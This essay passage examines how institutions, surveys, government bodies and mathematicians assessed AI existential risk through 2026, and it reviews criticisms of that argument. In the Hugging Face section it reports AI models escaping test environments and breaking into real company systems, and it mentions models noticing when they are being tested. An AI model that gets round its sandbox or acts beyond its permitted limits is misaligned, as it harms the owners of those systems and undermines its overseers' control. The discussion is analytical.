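Most AI researchers would never join a centre like CHAI, so a body representing the whole profession could provide better evidence of what they thought. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the AAAI, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Oren Etzioni, Thomas Dietterich and Andrew Ng, but nobody from FHI or Yudkowsky's institute.

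In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the panel they chaired was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, the singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel described these as ideas from futurists and science fiction, and suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely they were. The chairs wanted to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", but their interim report hardly gave one, beyond remarking that progress in AI had been relatively graceful and that AI scientists themselves found it somewhat disappointing.

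The panel was more worried about criminals. It recommended research on defences against malware that learns about its victims, although Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack. There were no examples of superintelligence either, but the panel was probably less worried about it because nobody had built anything like it, whereas malware already existed and needed only a small step to become clever. The panel also saw value in studying how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". So it rejected the AI risk argument but approved of some of the research that AI safety later took up.

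In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman wrote that the warnings in 2009 had come from outside AI and the panel had found them too alarmist, but that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He thought this was mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear, after more than 50 years of trying, which gave older planning and reasoning techniques something to work on. He admitted that researchers hadn't predicted the success of deep learning, and that many had given up on neural networks. The panel had been comfortable in 2009 partly because it misjudged the pace of progress. Selman and another panel member, Michael Wellman, later became investigators at CHAI. Etzioni and Ng remained sceptics, and most respondents to the AAAI's 2025 survey opposed pausing AGI research.

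A steering committee led by Russell began setting up the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) in May 2024. It now has more than 2,000 members, according to the CDAC Network, one of its affiliates. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* reports that Hinton and Bengio attended the association's first conference, at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025. The association closed that conference with a ten-point call to action, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). Its second conference, at UNESCO in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries.

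People join IASEAI because they already think that AI safety and ethics matter, so its support for the subject is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. The AAAI panel's scepticism was better evidence of that, though it has held up poorly since. IASEAI is probably more useful as a meeting place, because few other organisations have both AI ethics and AI safety researchers as members. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate.

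### Bletchley and the state institutes

Governments endorsed these concerns much later. In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration together with the European Union. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and named problems of control as one source of substantial risk. The declaration didn't mention extinction, but Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had mentioned it a few days earlier in a speech that quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement in full.

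Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at the time of the summit. Britain's grew out of a £100 million taskforce. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose measurements scientists in many fields rely on, and Paul Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety. Companies gave both institutes access to models before release, which university centres could not count on getting. This made the institutes potentially valuable to outsiders, who otherwise had to rely on companies' own claims about what their models could do. Other countries followed, and in November 2024 ten members, counting the EU as one, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its mission statement, the members promised a common technical understanding of the risks, based on the institutes' work and that of other scientists.

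Within about a year, all three bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and none on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In December the network adopted a new name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

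Both countries had changed governments since Bletchley, and no scientific finding prompted the new names. The British institute continued to study loss of control and launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. The American centre's new remit emphasised "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, which fits the AI risk argument less well. It would be a mistake for outsiders to read the new names as a scientific retraction, just as it was a mistake to read the 2023 names as a sign that scientists had settled the matter.

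### Scientific assessments

The countries at the Bletchley summit also agreed to support a review of the evidence on advanced AI, which came closer to a scientific judgement. Britain asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Ninety-six experts contributed to the 2025 edition. A group of writers drafted it, and senior advisers and reviewers from companies and civil society commented on it. A panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD also commented, but the experts had the final say. The report made no policy recommendations.

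The 2025 International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. It reported broad agreement that existing systems couldn't cause this, but no agreement about the next several years. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition also judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but warned that they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It added that models had become more likely to notice when they were being tested.

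This way of recording disagreement is honest, but it doesn't show how many experts held each view, so a biologist can't tell whether those who think loss of control implausible are a small minority or nearly everyone. The surveys of AI researchers don't settle that either, given their response rates. Still, a biologist who read the 2025 report would have learned that specialists disagreed, whereas in 2009 the profession would have told them that scientists were comfortable.

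Some sceptics distrusted the report because Bengio was already campaigning on the subject when Britain appointed him. His senior advisers included Hinton and Russell, but also Dietterich and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that forecasts of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. The presence of Dietterich and Narayanan makes it less likely that its writers overlooked the obvious objections, though it doesn't prove that either man agreed with every line.

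The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They cover AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, but not its military uses. A government can therefore support the panel without accepting the AI risk argument.

Both bodies invite comparison with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's environment and weather agencies founded in 1988.

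| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair and secretariat choose the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | The General Assembly appoints members proposed by the Secretary-General | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors; an elected bureau selects them |
| What governments do with the text | Comment on drafts | Discuss the findings | Comment on drafts, then approve the summary line by line |
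| How often it reports | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year | A full assessment every six or seven years |

The line-by-line approval is slow, and governments sometimes use it to soften a sentence. But a government that has approved the summary can't easily dismiss it afterwards. The IPCC also requires standard terms for uncertainty. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and a separate scale describes how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. The AI report's account of loss of control is not backed by anything as precise. That precision would be hard to achieve, because AI researchers have no record of past losses of control as serious as the report describes, whereas climate scientists can test their models against more than a century of temperature records. The AI report does have the advantage of speed, since at the IPCC's pace an assessment begun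 at Bletchley might not appear until about 2030.

### Leading, following and leaving

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was well ahead of scientific opinion, but most AI researchers ignored it for its first decade. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened after deep learning had already changed some minds, including Selman's. Sunak's speech is an example of a government closely following scientists. In the AI Impacts surveys, support for more safety research had risen by 2022, before any government had opened a safety institute. Institutions therefore did little to start the change in opinion, at least among AI researchers. They seem to have had more influence through the people they trained and employed. Jan Leike, who later led alignment work at OpenAI, spent time at FHI. The project that became AI Impacts also began there, so some of the best evidence about scientists' opinions comes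 from people FHI supported.

Counting institutions also exaggerates how much independent support there is, because some of them involve the same people. Russell may well be right, but he leads CHAI, chaired the committee that created IASEAI, sat on CSER's advisory board and advised Bengio's report, so these are not four independent judgements.

Nobody has measured how an institution's withdrawal affects credibility. FHI's closure probably did the subject little damage, though a closure in 2010 might have done much more. By the time FHI closed, work on the subject no longer depended on it. Its governance team had left the University of Oxford in 2021 to become an independent centre, and according to FHI's closing statement, companies, government agencies and other universities had taken up its questions.

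The United States has since stepped back from both international assessments. Bengio confirmed that it had not backed the 2026 edition of his report. In February 2026, it also voted against appointing the first members of the UN panel, but the General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. The country was withdrawing from other international bodies at the time, including the World Health Organization, so neither decision gives scientists elsewhere reliable evidence of its views on AI.

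## What mathematicians and security researchers saw for themselves in 2026

Scientists who have watched an AI system do their own kind of work can judge its abilities without relying on a university, a government or a Nobel laureate. Few scientists outside AI could do this until the summer of 2026, when mathematicians saw AI systems solve problems that their field had failed to solve for decades. In July, AI agents also broke into a real company's computers during a test, a kind of incident that security researchers understood. Some of the world's leading mathematicians concluded that there was an emergency, while the security researchers who spoke to the press were calmer.

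### Results that mathematicians could check

In May 2026 a model developed by OpenAI found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős proposed in 1946, as Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more of these pairs than his conjecture allows.

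Many mathematicians were still wary of the industry. On 2 June a group of them published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. A 17-member working group had spent eight months on the text. According to The Next Web (2026), the declaration told policymakers not to believe the hype and raised ethical concerns about the use of AI models for warfare and mass surveillance.

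Howlett reports in *The summer AI ate math* that in July ChatGPT solved two major open problems and Anthropic's Claude Fable then disproved the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can always undo the first. A single map with a constant non-zero determinant that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute this, because no other map can undo it.

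Claude's counterexample was short enough to fit in a tweet. Checking it took routine algebra, so a mathematician who distrusted everything Anthropic said could still confirm that its model had settled the question. No one could check Bostrom's argument about superintelligence or Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction this way.

On 24 July, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, the best-known living mathematician, told his field's largest congress that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, followed on 8 September. It was the first of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved in 20 years. Brune and van Erven (2026) note in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* that by late November AI had also helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous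 conjecture about prime numbers.

Mathematicians could read a finished proof, but they often couldn't tell how much human help or computing power had gone into it, or how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Howlett calls the mixture of OpenAI and Anthropic models behind the Navier–Stokes result "opaque". He also writes that AI companies see mathematics as a way to persuade investors that they are on the path to superintelligence. So the companies chose where to show off their systems and which results to announce.

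Still, a proof is either right or wrong, whatever the motive for publicising it, and mathematicians could also try the models themselves. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, had reason to wish otherwise, because his group was trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. He admits in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that language models have removed one of the main motivations for that work, and that the speed of the change surprised the group.

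### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration. Tao, one of the signers, posted the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signers accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but complained that the companies' race to do so was damaging the discipline.

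Solving a famous problem used to be a sign that somebody had understood something new. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the ideas, until a graduate student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists feared that companies were announcing solutions too fast for this to happen, often without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. They also worried about students, who develop their skills on problems that a machine may now solve first.

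"Misalignment" is a term from AI safety, where it usually means that an AI system's goals differ from those its makers intended. In the declaration, it means that the companies' goals differ from those of mathematicians. The reasoning resembles the AI safety idea of reward hacking. Solved problems were a useful measure of understanding, but the medallists think the measure is becoming useless now that companies pursue solved problems for their own sake. In their account, though, it is people who pursue the measure. They wrote that the outcome would depend largely on "the humans in control of this new technology", whereas the AI risk argument is that people may not stay in control.

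The 25 did say that all of humanity might face similar issues, but they meant losing sight of what work is for, so this text alone does not show that they were converted to the AI risk argument. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had recently become more concerned. A few months after appearing in a promotional video for OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that companies were racing to build "extremely powerful, autonomous AI technologies regardless of their actual value to society".

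Gowers agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but didn't sign the declaration, which calls problem-solving a tool for reaching the real goal of conceptual understanding. He thinks mathematicians range from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. He didn't want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that its temperament was wrong. He was also anxious to avoid a bitter split among mathematicians.

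Others were more critical. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who expects the objections to seem less convincing over time. He points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and compares the loss of hard problems to satellite navigation making longitude easy to find. In the other reply, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, says he thinks it naive to complain that corporations have commercial goals, and that universities had rewarded mathematicians for output long before machines became good at producing it.

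### The letter to the Royal Society

In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, dated 16 September, 42 mathematicians expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and its implications "for humanity and civilisation". All were Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and Nurse is its president. As evidence, they described seeing the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic go, in the previous three months, from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open research problems.

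The signers mainly asked the Royal Society to declare an AI ‘emergency’, as a Times Higher Education headline (2026) reported. Kovalenko (2026), in a Ukrainian summary of the story, reported that they also wanted the society to use its authority to convey that judgement to the government and the media.

The Oxford mathematician Ben Green argued for the letter in a guest post on Tao's blog, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026). He noted that people often responded to warnings about AI by asking whether they had heard it all before, or whether it was just company hype. He replied that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, "can see independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development should worry everyone.

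To support that claim, the letter stated that none of its signers had any significant involvement with AI companies. Tao, a Fellow of the society, supports the letter but wasn't eligible to sign because he has worked with the AI industry on several projects. Sceptics had suspected that Hubinger's warning, given while he worked for Anthropic, was a kind of marketing. They can't easily say the same of a number theorist with no shares in an AI company or contract with one.

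The rule excludes some of the people who know the systems best, and it depends on what counts as "significant". Gowers says OpenAI has never paid him, but he has contacts in its mathematics group, free use of its most expensive models and early access to some of them. Reasonable people could disagree about whether such ties should disqualify someone.

The rule keeps signers independent of the AI industry, but they can still have a stake in the matter. Mathematicians have built careers on solving problems that AI is now solving, which gives them a motive to want AI slowed down. A discipline that warns on behalf of civilisation is also claiming authority well outside its own field, which Gieryn would have called expansion. Neither point shows that the signers were wrong.

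The timing also makes it hard to establish that the signers reached their view independently. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the Navier–Stokes announcement both came on 8 September, just over a week before the letter. The signers had certainly seen the mathematics for themselves, but they had probably also seen the headlines about a 10% chance of extinction. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) describes the letter as following those warnings. The progress the signers observed may have alarmed them directly, or it may have made them more willing to believe insiders who were already alarmed.

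A version called *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026) invited support from the rest of the profession. Almost 200 people signed within a day, and Luckhurst put the later endorsements at about 500 in November. The Fields medallists' declaration attracted more than 7,200 signatures in its first five days. The declaration had more famous sponsors and its own website, so the gap doesn't measure opinion precisely. But it suggests that mathematicians were much easier to rally over the damage to mathematics than over the danger to civilisation.

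### The society's response

On 29 October the Royal Society held a conference, "Mathematics in the age of AI", which Green organised with his Oxford colleague Jon Keating. About 300 people filled the society's London headquarters, and at least 700 more followed online. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that Green opened by saying a golden age of mathematics was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat".

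The society published a summary note on 16 November. Its description of the meeting, reproduced in the blog Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), lists discovery, the checking of proofs, human understanding, publishing, recognition, research culture and early-career researchers, but not loss of control or extinction. So the conference dealt with the concerns of the Fields medallists rather than those of the 42. Luckhurst says it is unclear whether a conference is what the letter's signers had in mind. The society doesn't appear to have published a formal reply or declared an emergency.

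The Royal Society had addressed the subject before. After the Bletchley summit in 2023, it and three other British academies issued a statement, reproduced in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which said it was crucial to address both the immediate effects of AI and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". That wording committed the academies to very little. Declaring an emergency would have staked the society's reputation on a judgement about how AI will develop, which is outside the expertise of most of its Fellows, including the mathematicians who asked for the declaration.

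American mathematicians also concentrated on their profession. Thirty-two of them, from universities, government and industry, met at Harvard a week before the London conference. The Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) is mostly about hiring, funding, formal proof and the training of young researchers. AI safety appears in its main recommendations only as one of three aims for partnerships with industry and government, alongside discovery and human understanding.

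### From fast progress to loss of control

The AI risk argument requires that machines come to outperform people at most intellectual work, and that people then fail to keep them under control. The results in mathematics are strong evidence for the first claim but hardly any for the second, because a model that proves a theorem on request has done what its user wanted.

Suppose *c* is the probability that machines surpass people at most intellectual work by some date, and *d* is the probability of disaster if they do. The risk from this route is then *c* × *d*. Now suppose that the summer's results persuade two mathematicians to raise *c* from 30% to 90%. One of them thinks that *d* is 10%, so her estimate of the risk goes from 3% to 9%. The other thinks that *d* is 0.1%, so his goes from 0.03% to 0.09%. Both have tripled their estimates, and they are still a hundredfold apart. (All these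 figures are invented.)

The observation still matters. Many people had dismissed the argument because they thought superintelligence was too far off to worry about, as Etzioni did in 2016, and rapid progress in a field as hard as mathematics weakens that objection. In the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate between sceptics and worried specialists, much of the disagreement was about how soon the danger would arrive. Speed may also affect *d*, since disaster becomes more likely if systems improve faster than researchers can learn to control them. The 42 signers complained about the pace of development.

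However, progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to progress elsewhere. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, so developers can train a model on large numbers of attempts and reward the correct ones. No comparable check exists for running a company or making a medical decision, and it is also very hard to check whether an AI system has good intentions. If abilities grow fastest where success is easy to verify, AI could become very powerful while the methods for supervising it lag behind.

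Mathematicians who saw the same results have drawn very different conclusions from them. Nguyen welcomes machine-made proofs as an addition to the mathematical toolkit. Etingof and Gerovitch expect the profession to survive with a different purpose. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, calls 2026 the year mathematics changed, and he and Brune reject both "uncritical enthusiasm" and "defensive alarm". Their document is about the future of mathematics, so it isn't evidence of what either man thinks about extinction. A mathematician can accept that AI can do research mathematics without accepting the rest of the AI risk argument.

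### The break-in at Hugging Face

The security evidence is more directly about control of AI. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got around the controls and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Coxon told *Wired* that incidents like this had helped persuade him to speak out, though he thought the problem was broader.

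To people in AI safety, this looked like an early example of what they had predicted. The models had gone beyond the limits their developers set, in the real world rather than in a thought experiment. It was still far from the loss of control that the International AI Safety Report describes, in which nobody has a clear way to regain control. The models were also taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what they had been asked to do.

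Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". He didn't claim to know what would happen in future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. But he argued that if the immediate danger is agents getting into systems they shouldn't touch, better security may be easier to achieve than better-behaved agents. More than 100 organisations, including Trail of Bits and Anthropic, had by then signed an open letter from OpenAI calling for collective action on cyberdefence.

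Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, was less comfortable with the comparison to ordinary hacking. Existing defences were developed against human attackers, who need sleep, and she warned about what 10,000 AI agents could do working together. In her view, "a very motivated, smart collective" will eventually find a way in.

Two people are a small sample of security researchers, and both work for companies that sell security services, so they have some interest in presenting the problem as one those services can address. Their reading is still reasonable. Security researchers have spent decades dealing with intruders who find unguarded routes into networks, and much of that work stays the same when the intruder is an AI agent. Mathematicians had no precedent for a machine that does original research, which may be part of why they were more alarmed.

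But the break-in could be both a security problem and an alignment problem. Weak security explains how the models got out, but not why they tried, which is a question of alignment. Anthropic's account of its own incidents shifted toward alignment. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems on three occasions during tests mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it described these mainly as operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models themselves, saying that the faulty set-up had made the break-ins possible but that biased reasoning and recklessness had led the models to carry them out.

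Future incidents could help separate the two explanations. If poor isolation was the main cause, break-ins should become rare as companies improve their test environments. If the models' own tendencies matter more, more capable models should keep looking for ways around the better controls, and some will probably succeed.

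## Boundary work: disputes over whether AI risk counts as science

Outsiders could check the proofs and the break-ins of 2026 themselves, but some scholars think the AI risk argument doesn't deserve a scientific hearing. They object that it is science fiction, that the people making it aren't qualified, that it serves the AI industry, that it rests on a bad ideology, or that it distracts from harm AI already does. Gieryn would have called all of these objections boundary work, though some are much better than others.

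### The *Nature* editorial

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and contrasted them with serious discussion of actual risks. In passages quoted by Price, they compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes a further complaint, that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate. A biologist who had not formed a view could reasonably have taken all this as what scientists in general thought.

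Price, one of CSER's founders, and Matthew Connelly replied within a month in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and *Nature* printed a letter from them that October. Price then developed the reply into a paper about the burden of proof. Courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting the innocent is worse, and emergency rooms test many healthy people because missing a heart attack is worse. Price argues that if AI might kill everyone, wrongly dismissing the danger is by far the worse mistake, so the people who dismiss it carry the heavier burden of proof.

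Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the rate at about 1 in 100. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the whole species. He doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to show that AI falls below that limit.

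To illustrate the principle, suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would kill *L* people, and precautions would remove a share *r* of the risk. On average, the precautions save *prL* lives. Now suppose, with invented figures, that *L* is eight billion, *r* is 1%, and the same money could save 1,000 lives elsewhere. The precautions are then the better use of the money whenever *p* is above 1 in 80,000.

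But the answer depends heavily on *r*. If today's precautions would remove only a millionth of the risk, because nobody knows what kind of system they will have to work on, *p* must be above 12.5%. Price gives good reasons not to dismiss a disaster just because it is improbable, but he doesn't show that work on it now would achieve much, which many sceptics doubt.

Price does discuss another objection, known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, the objection goes, anyone can demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. He cites a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum for the probabilities, which won't persuade a sceptic, though the 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys supports him. His appeal to expertise is harder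 to defend, because the two sides disagree about who the experts are.

Less than three years after the editorial, *Nature* published the experiment on emergent misalignment. The experiment was about models that people could already use, so an editor could publish it and still think that talk of extinction was fearmongering.

### Speculation and science fiction

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". Scholars in several disciplines had similar complaints. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, one participant from the arts and humanities said that the wonderful stories in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make the subject easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk.

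An AI risk scenario's resemblance to fiction is weak evidence for or against it. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, decades before anyone built one. But the resemblance does give people a reason to check whether the scenario seems likely only because they have seen it in films.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a much better version of the objection, which the computer scientist Michael Littman made in a 2015 interview. He did not object to raising awareness, but he compared designing specific safety mechanisms for superintelligence to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars, and called the context "absurdly speculative". In the calculation above, he thought *r* was close to zero.

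The objection that AI safety researchers had nothing to test was reasonable in 2015 but is less so now. Researchers can now try safety methods on systems that write software, work for hours without supervision and sometimes break out of their test environments. But nobody has a superintelligence to test, and methods that work on current models may fail on a much more capable one. The objection still applies to detailed predictions of how such a machine would behave.

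Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also do boundary work. They sort objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the objections are mistaken. They distinguish AI risk sceptics, whom they respect, from AI risk "denialists", a word that suggests a comparison with people who reject climate science. Andrew Ng's view that the distant future is too uncertain to plan for may be wrong, but it doesn't contradict an established finding, as rejecting climate science does.

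Researchers in other disciplines can also repeat the dismissal without examining the argument, and readers new to the subject then learn that it has a bad reputation. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a 2025 paper on global health, mentions in passing that critics find talk of superintelligence and existential risk overly speculative, politically motivated and distracting.

### Who is qualified

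AI researchers had found AI safety too philosophical and complained that people who worried about superintelligence had never built a learning system. That complaint lost most of its force once Russell, Hinton and Bengio came to share the worry. Critics have since said that the field pays too little attention to people and institutions. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the charges that AI ethics and AI safety make against each other. One is that AI safety researchers come mostly from elite universities and are mostly affluent, secular white men, so they overlook how technology affects people unlike themselves. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a related point in *Science* in 2023. In the extract on the Social Science Research Council's page *AI safety on whose terms?*, they call the field's technical agenda inadequate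 and argue that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies people and institutions along with the machines, can limit the dangers of advanced AI.

Both complaints can be right, because the AI risk argument raises questions from different fields. Machine-learning researchers have expertise on the technical question of whether a model will resist correction, but no special authority on whether companies will release it anyway, which depends on competition, law and politics.

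### Who benefits

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives have found a more effective strategy, which is to draw attention to far worse harm that might come later instead of casting doubt on the harm their products do now.

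Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, bases his argument mostly on timing. He points out that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and then praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He also notes that the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 didn't pause.

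This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the weaker rules. Kayser-Bril also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but the Center for AI Safety organised it. His contrast with other industries is also awkward for his argument. He says even the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors. It presumably did so because frightened voters want regulation, so executives who exaggerate a danger to avoid regulation are taking a large risk.

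Swoboda and colleagues press this objection, arguing that ChatGPT explains the investment boom better than any warning does. They also mention a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's contracts discouraged staff from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be odd for a firm that wanted people to be afraid. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he also has an interest in the answer.

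The AI industry has profited from both alarm and reassurance about AI risk. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how OpenAI presents its work as a duty to steer humanity past "massive risks", while the investor Marc Andreessen calls slowing AI down "a form of murder" because AI could save lives. Both messages support building more AI, so a claim's usefulness to the industry is weak evidence of whether it is true. Commercial interest is a better reason to distrust the remedies a company prefers, such as rules it writes for itself.

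### Ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the most sweeping case against the field, arguing that it grew out of seven overlapping movements they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements hope that technology will transform human beings and carry them into space, or give great weight to the distant future. *Whose Safety?* (2026) summarises the argument, which connects AI safety's leading thinkers and organisations to a second wave of eugenics. Gebru and Torres say that the movements inherited early eugenicists' ideas about IQ, and that they promise utopia and threaten apocalypse much as a religion does.

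The argument helps explain why several people who feared superintelligence went on to found companies that are trying to build it. Gebru and Torres argue that fear of apocalypse gives believers a reason to build it first. *Whose Safety?* adds that the "humanity" these movements want to save has never really included Black people and other marginalised groups.

Bristow and colleagues report that AI safety researchers and others reply that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The second reply is persuasive. Karl Pearson was a committed eugenicist, but statisticians still use his correlation coefficient because anyone can check that it works. People can partly check the AI risk argument in the same way, and some of those who now accept it, including Hinton, reached it through their own work on neural networks.

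Ideology has more bearing on priorities. Bristow and colleagues describe AI safety's values as mainly utilitarian, with future generations counted among the people to protect, and AI ethics as giving priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Two people who agree on the probability of extinction could still disagree about how to spend a research budget, and experiments won't resolve that disagreement.

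### A test of the distraction claim

The claim that existential risk distracts from present harms is the easiest of the objections to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the risks. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ only in topic.

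If the distraction claim were right, people who had just read about extinction should have worried less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. On the whole they didn't:

| Effect of reading about existential risk | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
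| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happens (1–10 scale) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

(The significance labels allow for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold that many tests would produce three or four false alarms by chance.)

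The only result that looks like distraction is a drop of 0.42 points in the second study. Its p-value after correction was 0.051, just short of significance, and the effect didn't reappear in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted a result that helped AI safety. When she announced the result, she called existential risk "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* complained about the phrase but pointed out that any bias she had was against AI safety.

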